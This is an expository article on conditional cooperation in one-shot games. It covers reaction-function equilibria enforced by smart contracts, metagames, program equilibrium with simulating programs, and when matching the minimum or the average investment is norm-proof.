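# Conditional cooperation in one-shot games: matching the other's action, the minimum or the average

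## One-shot games and plans that depend on others' actions

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a common project if others do, or contributing more when they contribute more. Most theory about it concerns people who interact repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. People play a one-shot game only once, so they cannot reward or punish each other later. A rule such as "I will invest as much as you do" can still matter in such a game. How much it matters depends on what holds the player to the rule and which feature of the others' behaviour she matches.

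In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, and it depends on everyone's actions. In a simultaneous game, players choose without seeing one another's choices.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known one-shot game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a firearms charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment with this payoff structure in 1950, and Albert Tucker came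 up with the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

Silence counts as cooperating with the accomplice and confession as defecting. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, use the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each pair:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

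If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore a dominant action, one that gives a player more than any alternative whatever the others do. When both players follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

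Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing her own action alone. If one player switched to cooperating, her payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise her payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting.

A player's maxmin payoff is the highest payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. It is the best of the worst payoffs her actions can give her. Cooperating can leave her with 0, while defecting gives her at least 1, so her maxmin payoff is 1. This measures safety and need not predict what sensible people do. Preparing for the worst makes most sense against an opponent who gains from her losses, but in many games the other player is happy to see her do well.

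### Two investment games

Members of larger groups usually choose how much to contribute as well as whether to contribute. Suppose each of n players invests a whole number of units between 0 and H, where a_i is player i's investment. Everyone receives the same return, and each player pays for her own investment. Two games of this form differ only in how the return depends on the investments.

In the public-good game the return depends on the total:

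u_i = λ · (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n) − a_i, with 1/n < λ < 1.

Here u_i is player i's payoff, and λ is the amount every player receives for each unit anyone invests. Investing a unit costs a player 1 and returns only λ to her, so she loses 1 − λ, but the group as a whole receives nλ, which is more than 1. This conflict requires both bounds on λ, because the investor would lose nothing if λ were 1 or more, and the group would gain nothing if λ were 1/n or less.

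Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had groups of four play the game with λ = 0.4. Each member had 20 tokens and kept whatever she did not invest, which adds 20 to every payoff without changing the incentives. If nobody invests, everyone ends with 20. If all four invest everything, the total is 80 and everyone ends with 32. But if three invest everything and the fourth invests nothing, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. A member gains 0.6 from each token she withholds, whatever the others do. Investing zero is therefore the dominant action, and everybody investing zero is the only Nash equilibrium.

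In the weakest-link game the return depends on the lowest investment in the group:

u_i = λ · (lowest a) − a_i, with λ > 1.

The divisions of a firm play a similar game when the poorest component limits the quality of the product. If λ = 2 and the lowest investment among the others is 4, a player who also invests 4 gets 8 − 4 = 4. If she invests 5, the return stays at 8 and she gets 3. If she invests 3, the return falls to 6 and she again gets 3. Her best choice is therefore to match the lowest investment among the others. When everyone invests the same amount, no one gains by changing her investment alone, so every common level from 0 to H is a Nash equilibrium.

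All players prefer the equilibria with higher investment, since each receives (λ − 1)a at a common level a. Risk deters them from investing more. With λ = 2 and H = 6, a player who invests 6 gets 6 if all the others do the same and −6 if even one invests nothing. Only an investment of 0 guarantees her the maxmin payoff, which is 0 in this game and also in the public-good game without the endowment.

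For two players who can invest only 0 or 1, the public-good game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With λ = 0.75, each player earns 0.5 if both invest and 0 if neither does, while a lone investor loses 0.25 and her partner gains 0.75. With the same two choices, the weakest-link game is a stag hunt, named after a fable in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. A player who is sure her partner will cooperate earns more by cooperating in a stag hunt, but more by refusing in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

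### Reaction functions and fixed points

A reaction function is a rule that gives a player's action for every combination of actions by the others. Economists who study competition between two firms often use the term more narrowly. *Reaction curves*, a short account of the standard diagram for such markets, equates it with the best-reply function, which gives a firm's most profitable action against each action of its rival. Gudmundsson and Hougaard allow any rule, including rules that call for actions against the player's immediate interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the best reply is always to defect, but a player could adopt any of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other's action, or do the opposite. The first two are constant reactions, which prescribe the same action whatever the others do.

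A set of actions is a fixed point if it is consistent with every player's rule, meaning that each player's action is what her reaction function prescribes, given the others' actions. The table below lists the fixed points for every pair of rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and the row player's action comes first.

| | Always C | Always D | Match | Opposite |
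|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always C** | CC | CD | CC | CD |
| **Always D** | DC | DD | DD | DC |
| **Match** | CC | DD | CC or DD | none |
| **Opposite** | DC | CD | none | CD or DC |

If at least one player's action is unconditional, there is exactly one fixed point, meaning a pair of actions that satisfies both players' rules. If one player matches and the other does the opposite, there is no fixed point. If both match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points, and the rules don't determine which one occurs. Likewise, in the investment games, when everybody matches everybody else, a common investment of 0 and a common investment of H are both fixed points.

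Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided both difficulties by arranging games in a hierarchy. One player's rule can respond to the other's plain actions, and the other player's rule can respond to the choice of that rule, so the two rules never refer to each other in a circle. Gudmundsson and Hougaard allow this circularity and work with the fixed points directly. Their solution concept, reaction-function equilibrium, requires that one fixed point be at least as good for everyone as any other and that no player gain by changing only her own rule.

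### What reacting can mean when nobody moves second

Players who move once and simultaneously cannot observe each other's actions and respond, so it is puzzling to speak of their "reactions". Maskin and Tirole (1987) raise this objection in a footnote to *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III*, about the textbook model of two firms that choose their quantities at the same time. They write that the model's so-called reaction functions do not deserve the name because "in a one-period model, there is no opportunity to react". In their own model, the firms move in alternate periods and each must keep its quantity for two periods, so its rival can respond to a quantity that is already fixed.

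In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players still defect when one moves after seeing the other's choice. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose harvest comes first has no reason to return the favour once he has been helped. In the payoffs above, the second mover gets 3 rather than 2 by defecting if the first has cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the first has defected, so she defects either way. The first mover foresees this and defects too, because the second mover cannot make a believable promise to return cooperation.

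One way for players to react to each other in a single play, without seeing anyone act, is to make binding conditional commitments. Each player fixes a rule beforehand and cannot depart from it. A mechanism then finds a fixed point of all the rules and carries out the corresponding actions. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose using smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that nobody can alter after their release. A player writes her reaction function into a contract and deposits the most she could have to invest. A coordinating contract collects the rules and deposits, computes a fixed point, makes the investments and returns the unused money.

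Negotiation can also make one player's action depend on another's, if people keep to what they have agreed. Ohtsuki (2018), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Coordinated Cooperation*, models players who announce an intention to cooperate or defect and then revise it one at a time, in random order, until no one's rule calls for a further change. They then play the game once and do as they last announced, since the model excludes lying. Suppose two players both follow the matching rule, which allows them to settle on either mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Each initially intends to cooperate with probability p, independently of the other. If their first intentions agree, neither player changes. The probability that both start out intending to cooperate is p². If the intentions differ, whoever revises first adopts the other's, so the pair is equally likely to end in cooperation or defection.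 The total probability of mutual cooperation is therefore p² + p(1 − p) = p.

Theorists usually study conditional cooperation through tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A tit-for-tat player can punish a defection only after suffering it, whereas binding rules set everyone's actions together before anyone has contributed anything.

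A reaction function can also be a schedule that a person states in advance to an experimenter. Fischbacher and colleagues asked participants to write down what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20. Each participant also named a single unconditional contribution. A random draw then selected one member of each group. The other three contributed their unconditional amounts, and her schedule determined her contribution. The schedule is binding in the sense that it affects real payments. But her contribution depends only on three fixed amounts, never on another schedule, so the problem of several fixed points or none cannot arise. She also cannot use her schedule to make the others contribute more, because their amounts do not depend on it. For a person who cares only about her own money, the best schedule is zero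 in every row. Because the game is played only once, a rising schedule cannot be an investment in reputation, whereas a tit-for-tat player may cooperate for the sake of later rounds.

In the remaining sense, a person may form an expectation about what the others will do and choose her action to match it, without any commitment or mechanism. If her expectation is wrong, the outcome need not be a fixed point of anybody's rule. In the weakest-link game, self-interest is enough to explain this behaviour, since her best reply is to match the lowest investment she expects. In the public-good game, she earns more by contributing zero whatever she expects, so matching must come from some other motive or from a misunderstanding of the game. Matching an expectation also differs from tit-for-tat, in which a player copies a move she has seen and so gives the other a reason to cooperate next time. In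 a one-shot game, the other player learns of the matching too late to respond.

### The minimum, the median and the average

With more than one other player, "matching the others" is ambiguous. Suppose four people play an investment game and three of them invest 3, 6 and 12. The fourth can match the minimum and invest 3, match the median and invest 6, or match the average and invest 7.

In the public-good game with λ = 0.4 and no endowment, the fourth player's payoff is 6.6 if she matches the minimum, 4.8 if she matches the median and 4.2 if she matches the average. Moving from the minimum to the average lowers her payoff by 2.4 and raises each of the other three players' payoffs by 1.6. In the weakest-link game with λ = 2, investing more than the minimum benefits nobody, because the lowest investment remains 3 and the common return remains 6. Her payoff is 3 if she matches the minimum, 0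 if she matches the median and −1 if she matches the average.

With two players, there is only one other investment, so the minimum, median and average are the same and all the rules reduce to matching the other player's action.

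## How binding conditional plans can support cooperation in a single play

If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma both commit to matching each other, they can end at mutual cooperation or at mutual defection. Whether they want to commit depends on which outcome they expect. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of rules by the fixed point she likes best. Under this assumption, and with binding commitments, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

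### Choosing rules instead of actions

In a reaction-function game, each player i commits to a reaction function R_i. A contract then looks for fixed points a, where a_i = R_i(a_−i) for every player. Here a_−i stands for the actions of everyone except i. If R is the whole set of rules, player i's payoff from it is

U_i(R) = the highest u_i(a) among the fixed points a of R, or −∞ if R has no fixed point.

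In a reaction-function equilibrium, no player can raise her own U_i by changing only her rule, and one fixed point is at least as good for everyone as any other. Without such a fixed point, players could judge the same rules by different outcomes. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go together, the one whose favourite they attend gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get 0. When both commit to matching the other's choice, going to either event together is a fixed point, and each player expects a different one.

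To test for an equilibrium, it is enough to check whether any player would gain by switching to a constant reaction, which is the same action whatever the others do. Checking every possible rule is manageable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player has only four, but in a group of four with investments from 0 to 20, a single rule has 9,261 entries, one for each combination of the other three investments. Suppose a player could switch to some elaborate rule and reach a fixed point a′ that she prefers. The others' actions at a′ already agree with their rules, so a′ is still a fixed point if she commits to her own part of it whatever the others do. She can therefore reach a′ with a constant reaction too.

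In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who match each other both value their rules at 2, the payoff from mutual cooperation. If one switches to always defecting, mutual defection is the only fixed point and she gets 1. If she switches to always cooperating, she still gets 2. Neither switch helps her, so it is an equilibrium for both to match. No other pair of rules supports mutual cooperation. Each player must cooperate if the other does, or mutual cooperation would not be a fixed point. Each must also defect if the other does, or the other could always defect and get 3.

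Best replies do not always form an equilibrium, because a commitment changes what the other player's rule prescribes. Gudmundsson and Hougaard illustrate this with the following game.

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

The column player gets a higher payoff from x than from y whatever the row player does. If both use their best replies, the only fixed point is (a, x), which gives each player a payoff of 1. But if the column player commits to y, her dominated action, the row player's rule selects b, and she gets 2 instead of 1.

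Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one reaction-function equilibrium, even without randomisation. One can be found by having the players move in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier moves, and solving the game backwards from the last mover. Each player's plan is then a reaction function that depends only on the actions of the players before her, so there is no circular dependence and exactly one fixed point exists. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The game has no Nash equilibrium without randomisation, but it has a reaction-function equilibrium in which one player always shows heads and the other chooses the winning reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method yields only mutual defection, since both players defect when they move in turn. Cooperation requires each player's reaction function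 to depend on the other's action.

### What two players can support

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that an equilibrium can support an outcome of a two-player game exactly when each player gets at least her maxmin payoff from it. Their proof constructs rules in which each player promises to do her part of the outcome if the other does hers, and threatens to answer any other action with whatever leaves the other player worst off.

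Suppose player 1 considers committing to some other action b. Under player 2's rule, she would then get the lowest payoff b can give. Her maxmin payoff is the highest of these lowest payoffs across all her actions, so b gives her no more than that. Since a* gives her at least her maxmin payoff, she has no reason to switch. By the same comparison, any other fixed point of the two rules is no better than a* for either player, so they agree on which one to use.

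The maxmin condition is also necessary. A player who gets less than her maxmin payoff can commit to an action that guarantees it. The other player's rule specifies one response to that action, so there is exactly one fixed point, where she gets at least her maxmin payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the condition. An outcome in which only one player cooperates fails it, because the cooperator gets 0 when she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. In Battle of the Sexes, the maxmin payoff is 0, so even attending different events meets the condition. Suppose each player commits to attending whichever event the other does not. All the fixed points pay both players 0, and neither can do better by changing only their own plan, because whichever event one commits to, the other attends the different one. Binding plans can therefore sustain bad outcomes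 as well as good ones.

The theorem resembles the folk theorems for infinitely repeated games, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs above what the others can force on them, for instance by cooperating until someone defects and punishing from then on. A promise-and-threat rule achieves this in a single play. It doesn't require patience, because no one ever gains from a surprise defection.

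### Rules that protect their owner

Carrying out a threat can hurt the player who made it. She won't have to if the other player has committed to the rule she expects, but she may not be sure of that. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore look for safe reaction functions, which guarantee a player at least her maxmin payoff whatever actions the others take. They illustrate the idea with a stag hunt.

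| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Hunting hare guarantees 2, while hunting stag can leave a player with nothing, so a cautious player who cannot commit will favour hare. A player who commits to matching hunts stag only if her partner does, so she gets either 3 or 2. If both commit to matching, they can hunt stag in equilibrium without having to trust each other. Matching is also safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives a player 2 or 1, never 0.

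If the players' safe actions together form a Nash equilibrium, a safe reaction-function equilibrium exists. Whenever a safe equilibrium exists, at least one has a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. To prove this, Gudmundsson and Hougaard change a single entry in each player's rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players can start with the safe rule of always defecting. Mutual cooperation would be better for both, so each switches to cooperating if the other cooperates and still defects if the other defects, which is the matching rule.

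Other games have no safe equilibrium at all:

| | Wait | Share | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Share** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Grab** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 1 by waiting. If the row player grabs, the column player's only safe answer is to wait, because sharing or grabbing would pay her 0. The row player can therefore commit to grabbing and collect 3. The column player can do the same, but no outcome pays both players 3. Supporting the attractive outcome in which both share requires an unsafe threat to accept 0 in order to stop the other player from getting 3.

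### Why larger groups can support almost anything

Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that the maxmin condition is unnecessary with at least four players, or with at least three players who have three or more actions each. In these games, every outcome is supported by some equilibrium.

In the three-player construction, players 0, 1 and 2 each invest 0, 1 or 2. To support the outcome in which everyone invests 0, each player invests 0 if the other two do. Otherwise, player i invests whatever makes the total leave remainder i when divided by 3. For example, if the players invest 0, 1 and 1 respectively, the total is 2, so player 2's investment agrees with her rule. The other two investments conflict with their rules, which prescribe 1 for player 0 and 0 for player 1. Because a total has only one remainder, at least two players' investments conflict with their rules at every outcome except the intended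 one. Everyone investing 0 is therefore the only outcome consistent with all three rules. If one player changes her rule, at least one conflict remains at every other outcome, so no single player can create a new fixed point.

With four or more players, two actions each are enough. The players form a ring and each responds only to her two neighbours. The exception is three players with two actions each, who cannot support an outcome that all three rank last.

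These rules ignore payoffs, so they can support outcomes that nobody would accept in practice. In the public-good game with four players, λ = 0.4, investments up to 20 and no endowment, one equilibrium has a single player investing 20 and the others nothing, which leaves her with 8 − 20 = −12. She could guarantee 0 in the ordinary game by not investing. Under these rules, if she commits to investing nothing, the other players' rules leave no fixed point, which counts as worse than −12 in the model.

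If every outcome is an equilibrium, then equilibrium alone cannot predict what a group will do. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call their construction "highly artificial" and use safety to narrow the set of equilibrium outcomes, since safe rules can never support an outcome that gives anyone less than their maxmin payoff. For investment games, they add further conditions, which lead to matching the minimum or the average.

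### What happens with several fixed points, or none

The case for cooperation relies heavily on optimism. Gudmundsson and Hougaard do not work out what happens if players judge rules by their worst fixed point instead, but a short calculation shows that mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium outcome. When both players match, the worst fixed point is mutual defection, which gives each player 1. If one of them switches to always cooperating, the only fixed point is mutual cooperation, and she gets 2, so matching by both is not an equilibrium. The new pair of rules is not an equilibrium either, because the remaining matcher could get 3 by always defecting. Checking all sixteen pairs this way leaves one equilibrium, in which both players always defect.

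Suppose a player thinks that two matching rules will lead to cooperation with probability q. Against a matcher, her expected payoff is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q if she also matches, and 2 if she always cooperates. If she has even slight doubt, so that q < 1, she prefers to cooperate unconditionally, and the other player then gains by defecting.

The contract could remove this doubt. Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention that players could agree beforehand on a selection function, which picks one fixed point from any set. If the contract's code always picks the fixed point that is best for everybody, when one exists, two matchers who know the code can expect 2 without having to be optimistic.

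The payoff of −∞ for rules with no fixed point also needs justification. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe it as a normalisation. Without a fixed point, the model has no outcome to evaluate, so they rank this case last. This ranking is reasonable in bargaining if any agreement is better than none. The penalty matters little for deviations in two-player games, because a player can always ensure a fixed point by committing to one action. But in larger groups, the result that anything is possible depends on it.

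Suppose the contract instead returned all deposits and nobody invested. Everyone in the investment games would then get 0, which is the maxmin payoff. The lone investor with −12 could commit to investing nothing and get at least 0, whether or not the other rules left a fixed point, so no equilibrium could give anyone less than 0. The remainder and ring constructions would still support every outcome that gives everyone 0 or more. A refund would therefore restore the two-player condition in these games, but many equilibria would remain.

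Restricting the rules to monotone reaction functions guarantees a fixed point. A reaction function is monotone if its owner never invests less when others invest more. To find a fixed point, the contract can start with everyone at the maximum H, apply all the rules at once, and repeat until nothing changes. Investments never rise during this process. For example, suppose H is 6, player 1 matches player 2, and player 2 matches player 1 up to a limit of 4. The investments go from (6, 6) to (6, 4) and then to (4, 4), where they stay. Each round that changes anything lowers total investment by at least one unit, so with n players there are at most nH such rounds. For four players and a maximum of 20, that is 80 rounds, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 194,481 outcomes.

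Starting from zero would also reach a fixed point, but the lowest one. Two players who simply match each other stay at H if the contract starts from H and at 0 if it starts from 0, so whether their commitment produces any cooperation depends on the starting point.

### What escrow must deliver

An escrow holds money that its owner cannot take back until stated conditions are met. To bind a player to a conditional rule, it must stop her from withdrawing after she learns the result, because she would still gain by defecting once the contract settles on mutual cooperation. Her deposit must also cover the most her rule could require, since the contract cannot otherwise carry out the rule.

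The contract must also control the action the players commit to, which is straightforward if that action is a transfer of money, as in the investment games. If two firms promise effort or quality, code can release a payment but cannot do the work, so someone has to measure what each firm has done. The game's payoffs must also include all the players' incentives, because a side payment for investing less would change the payoffs that make the rules an equilibrium.

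Secrecy is less important for a matching rule because the other player can't exploit the rule by seeing it first. If she learns of it before she chooses her own, she can get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. Experimenters have built mechanisms with binding offers in the laboratory, where they can enforce the commitments themselves.

### From metagames to programs and commitment devices

In 1971, Nigel Howard introduced a hierarchy of rules that he called metagames. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes the hierarchy as infinite, with rules at each level that respond to the other player's rules one level down.

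Two levels of response are enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The column player chooses one of the four rules for responding to the row player's action, and the row player chooses a plan that gives an action for each of those rules. If the column player chooses matching, and the row player's plan is to cooperate against matching and defect against every other rule, both cooperate and get 2. If the column player switches to another rule, the row player defects and the column player gets at most 1. If the row player switches to a plan that defects against matching, the column player also defects and the row player gets 1.

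Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames*, presented the solution as descriptive rather than normative. This matters because a player who has thought through these levels without binding herself to anything still gains by defecting in the actual game. Kalai and colleagues write that the model had few applications, perhaps because of its complexity.

Another way to link simultaneous choices is to appeal to similarity. J. V. Howard (1988), not to be confused with Nigel Howard, discusses Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument that two equally rational players in identical positions will make the same decision, so each should cooperate. The argument assumes that the choices coincide, which computer programs can ensure. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing this use of programs and Moshe Tennenholtz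 with formalising it.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has players submit programs that can read each other's text and compare it with their own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets a payoff of at most 1, so neither wants to switch. It is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any Nash equilibrium in plain actions remains an equilibrium when each action is replaced by a program that always plays it.

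Tennenholtz extends the method to any number of players. Each submits the same program, which lists everyone's part in the intended outcome and a punishment for each player who might deviate. If the text of one player's program differs, the others' programs carry out the punishment listed for her. Programs respond to each other's text rather than actions, so there is no circularity, and every combination of valid programs directly determines a result.

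Reaction functions can punish a deviator more harshly than Tennenholtz's programs can, so they can support some outcomes that the programs cannot. Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, and a punisher chooses without seeing the deviator's realised action. In Matching Pennies, with 1 for winning and −1 for losing, the punisher can hold the deviator to an average of 0. A reaction function responds to the action itself and can hold the deviator to −1.

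Kalai and colleagues generalise from programs to any device that commits a player, such as an agent, a contract or an advertisement. They require each device to respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces. Otherwise, two shops could both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, and no pair of prices would satisfy both. In one example, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough or a flexible lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible ones cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and the couple cooperate.

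Their devices can also arrange a joint lottery, which makes a difference in the following game.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting guarantees 2, so a reaction-function equilibrium can support only the outcome in which both fight. If players can randomise independently, their best symmetric choice is to fight with probability 5/8, which gives each an average of 3.125. A fair lottery to decide which of them relinquishes would give each an average of 5. The players' devices can run this lottery without an outsider. Each device submits a number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole unit and use the remainder to draw the outcome. If one player picks her number at random, the other cannot bias the draw. If the devices name different lotteries, both players fight.

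Kalai and colleagues show that such lotteries can produce any average payoffs possible in a two-player game, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold her down to. The players still have to agree on a device. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an office full of possible contracts, where a sale goes ahead only if both sign the same one. The buyer and seller are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but quite likely to if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding.

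### Programs that run one another

This need for agreement is extreme when programs cooperate only if their texts are identical. In Daniel Filan's 2026 interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that cooperation can turn into defection because one program has an extra space, or says "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". Gudmundsson and Hougaard object that a program that compares texts would defect even against one that always cooperates. A matching rule tolerates these differences because it depends only on the other player's action. However, two matching rules allow mutual defection as well as cooperation, while two identical programs of this kind cooperate.

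Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, combines the advantages of both. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent's program acts against it and copies the result. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every step has a probability ε of ending the chain in cooperation. Each program in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.1, a chain contains nine simulations on average.

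The program resembles tit-for-tat. Two matching players reach the fixed point where both cooperate, because every chain of copying begins with cooperation. An opponent who always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating if ε is below one half.

Programs can also use mathematical proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two such programs cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with one another. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation because one can run a complicated program, such as a large neural network,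 even though it may be impossible to prove anything about it. Robustness remains an informal idea in this work. Oesterheld tells Filan that it is not a solution concept like Nash equilibrium, which does not distinguish the fragile text comparison from the sturdier programs.

In larger groups, the number of simulations can grow without limit. If a program simulates both of its opponents, each simulation can start two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that for ε below one half, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε = 0.1.

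Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion and is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1, while a defector keeps 2 for herself. Each program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies one of the other two at random. Suppose one player deviates and defects with probability q. Another player's program copies her directly with probability (1 − ε)/2, and with the same probability it copies the third player, whose program may have copied the deviator. If p is the probability that each of the others defects, then

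p = (1 − ε)q/2 + (1 − ε)p/2, which gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

A player who defects gains q but loses 2p, because each of the others then withholds 1 from her. She does not benefit from defecting if ε is at most one third.

This works because defection punishes everyone at once, so nobody needs to know who started it. In other games, a punishment has to target the player who defected first. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which player 1 can only transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3, or from player 3 to player 2. If she simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, she cannot tell whether player 2 started it or was responding to a defection by player 3.

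Their improved program first draws a random number of earlier rounds for an imagined repeated game. It then simulates all the players in those rounds by changing the random numbers it passes to their programs. Each simulation has fewer earlier rounds than the one that started it, so the process ends, and the program can identify who defected first. If all programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any feasible average payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to.

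Without shared random numbers, the programs are at different rounds, so one may detect a deviation that another misses. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate defects with probability 3/4, so that each of the others independently detects it with at most that probability. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and the defector averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, she averages about 10.66. Both averages are higher than the 10 she would get if everyone cooperated. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that relies only on simulating the others can secure full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers.

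The problem disappears if each player's action adds a separate amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. For such games, Cooper and colleagues use independent random numbers to recover the full range of payoffs above each player's threat level. The public-good game has this form, since each unit invested pays every player λ regardless of who else invests.

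## When to match the minimum and when to match the average

Binding rules can support almost any outcome in a group of four or more, so a player needs a reason to commit to one rule rather than another. For a player who does not know which rules the others will choose, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the minimum in weakest-link games and matching the average, rounded down, in public-good games. The case for the minimum is stronger, because in a weakest-link game it is also the most profitable reply to whatever the others invest. In a public-good game, matching the minimum deters free riding, as matching the average does, and the argument for the average depends on an extra condition that many people's choices violate.

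The analysis covers monotone rules, under which a player never invests less when others invest more. It applies to games in which each player's payoff is a common return minus her own investment.

### Rules that fit in with any norm

A rule exhibits conditional collaboration if a player who follows it matches the others whenever they all invest the same amount, and otherwise invests something between their minimum and their maximum. If the other three players invest 6 each, she must invest 6. If they invest 3, 6 and 12, she can invest anything from 3 to 12. Matching the minimum, the median, the maximum or the rounded average all qualify. Free riding, which means investing nothing whatever the others invest, does not qualify, and neither does always investing H. With two players, only matching the other's action qualifies.

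Norm-proofness is a condition on payoffs. A norm is a monotone rule that everybody follows and that takes no account of who invested which amount. A rule R* is norm-proof if a player who uses it while the others follow a norm gets at least as much as she would by following the norm herself. This has to hold for every norm R:

U_i(R*_i, R_−i) ≥ U_i(R).

As before, U_i is her payoff at the fixed point she likes best.

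In the four-player public-good game with λ = 0.4, each player has 20 tokens and keeps what she does not invest. If the norm is to invest 20 when everyone else does and otherwise nothing, a player who follows it earns 32 and a free rider earns 20, so free riding is not norm-proof. Always investing 20 is not norm-proof either, because when the norm is to invest nothing, a player who invests 20 earns 8 and one who follows the norm earns 20.

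A norm-proof rule need not be the best reply to a norm. If everyone else always invests 20, a player gets 32 by also investing 20 and 44 by free riding, but the rule only has to secure the 32.

For monotone rules in the weakest-link and public-good games, norm-proofness and conditional collaboration coincide. A norm-proof rule must copy the others when they agree. To show this for any level α, consider the norm "invest α if everyone else invests at least α, and otherwise nothing". Its best fixed point has everyone investing α. Suppose one player's rule sets a different amount when the others invest α.

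- If it calls for less than α, the others' rule tells them to invest nothing, so they cannot stay at α. With the others at zero, she gets no more than she would if nobody invested.
- If it calls for more than α, the others stay at α, but she pays for extra units that return her less than they cost.

Either way, her payoff is lower than it would have been under the norm. A norm-proof rule must therefore have her invest α whenever the others all invest α, for every α. When the others invest different amounts, monotonicity limits what she can invest. If they invest 3, 6 and 12, she must invest at least 3, as she would if they all invested 3, and at most 12, as she would if they all invested 12. Conditional collaboration requires this same range.

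The proof in the other direction uses the fact that all players invest the same amount at any fixed point of a norm. Suppose instead that player 1 invested the least, 3, and player 2 the most, 12. They see the same investments by everyone else, but player 1 also sees a 12 where player 2 sees a 3. Since both follow the same monotone rule, player 1 should invest at least as much as player 2, which contradicts the assumption. Now suppose a player replaces the norm with a rule that matches the others whenever they all invest the same amount. The norm's fixed point stays in place, so she gets at least as much as she would have under the norm.

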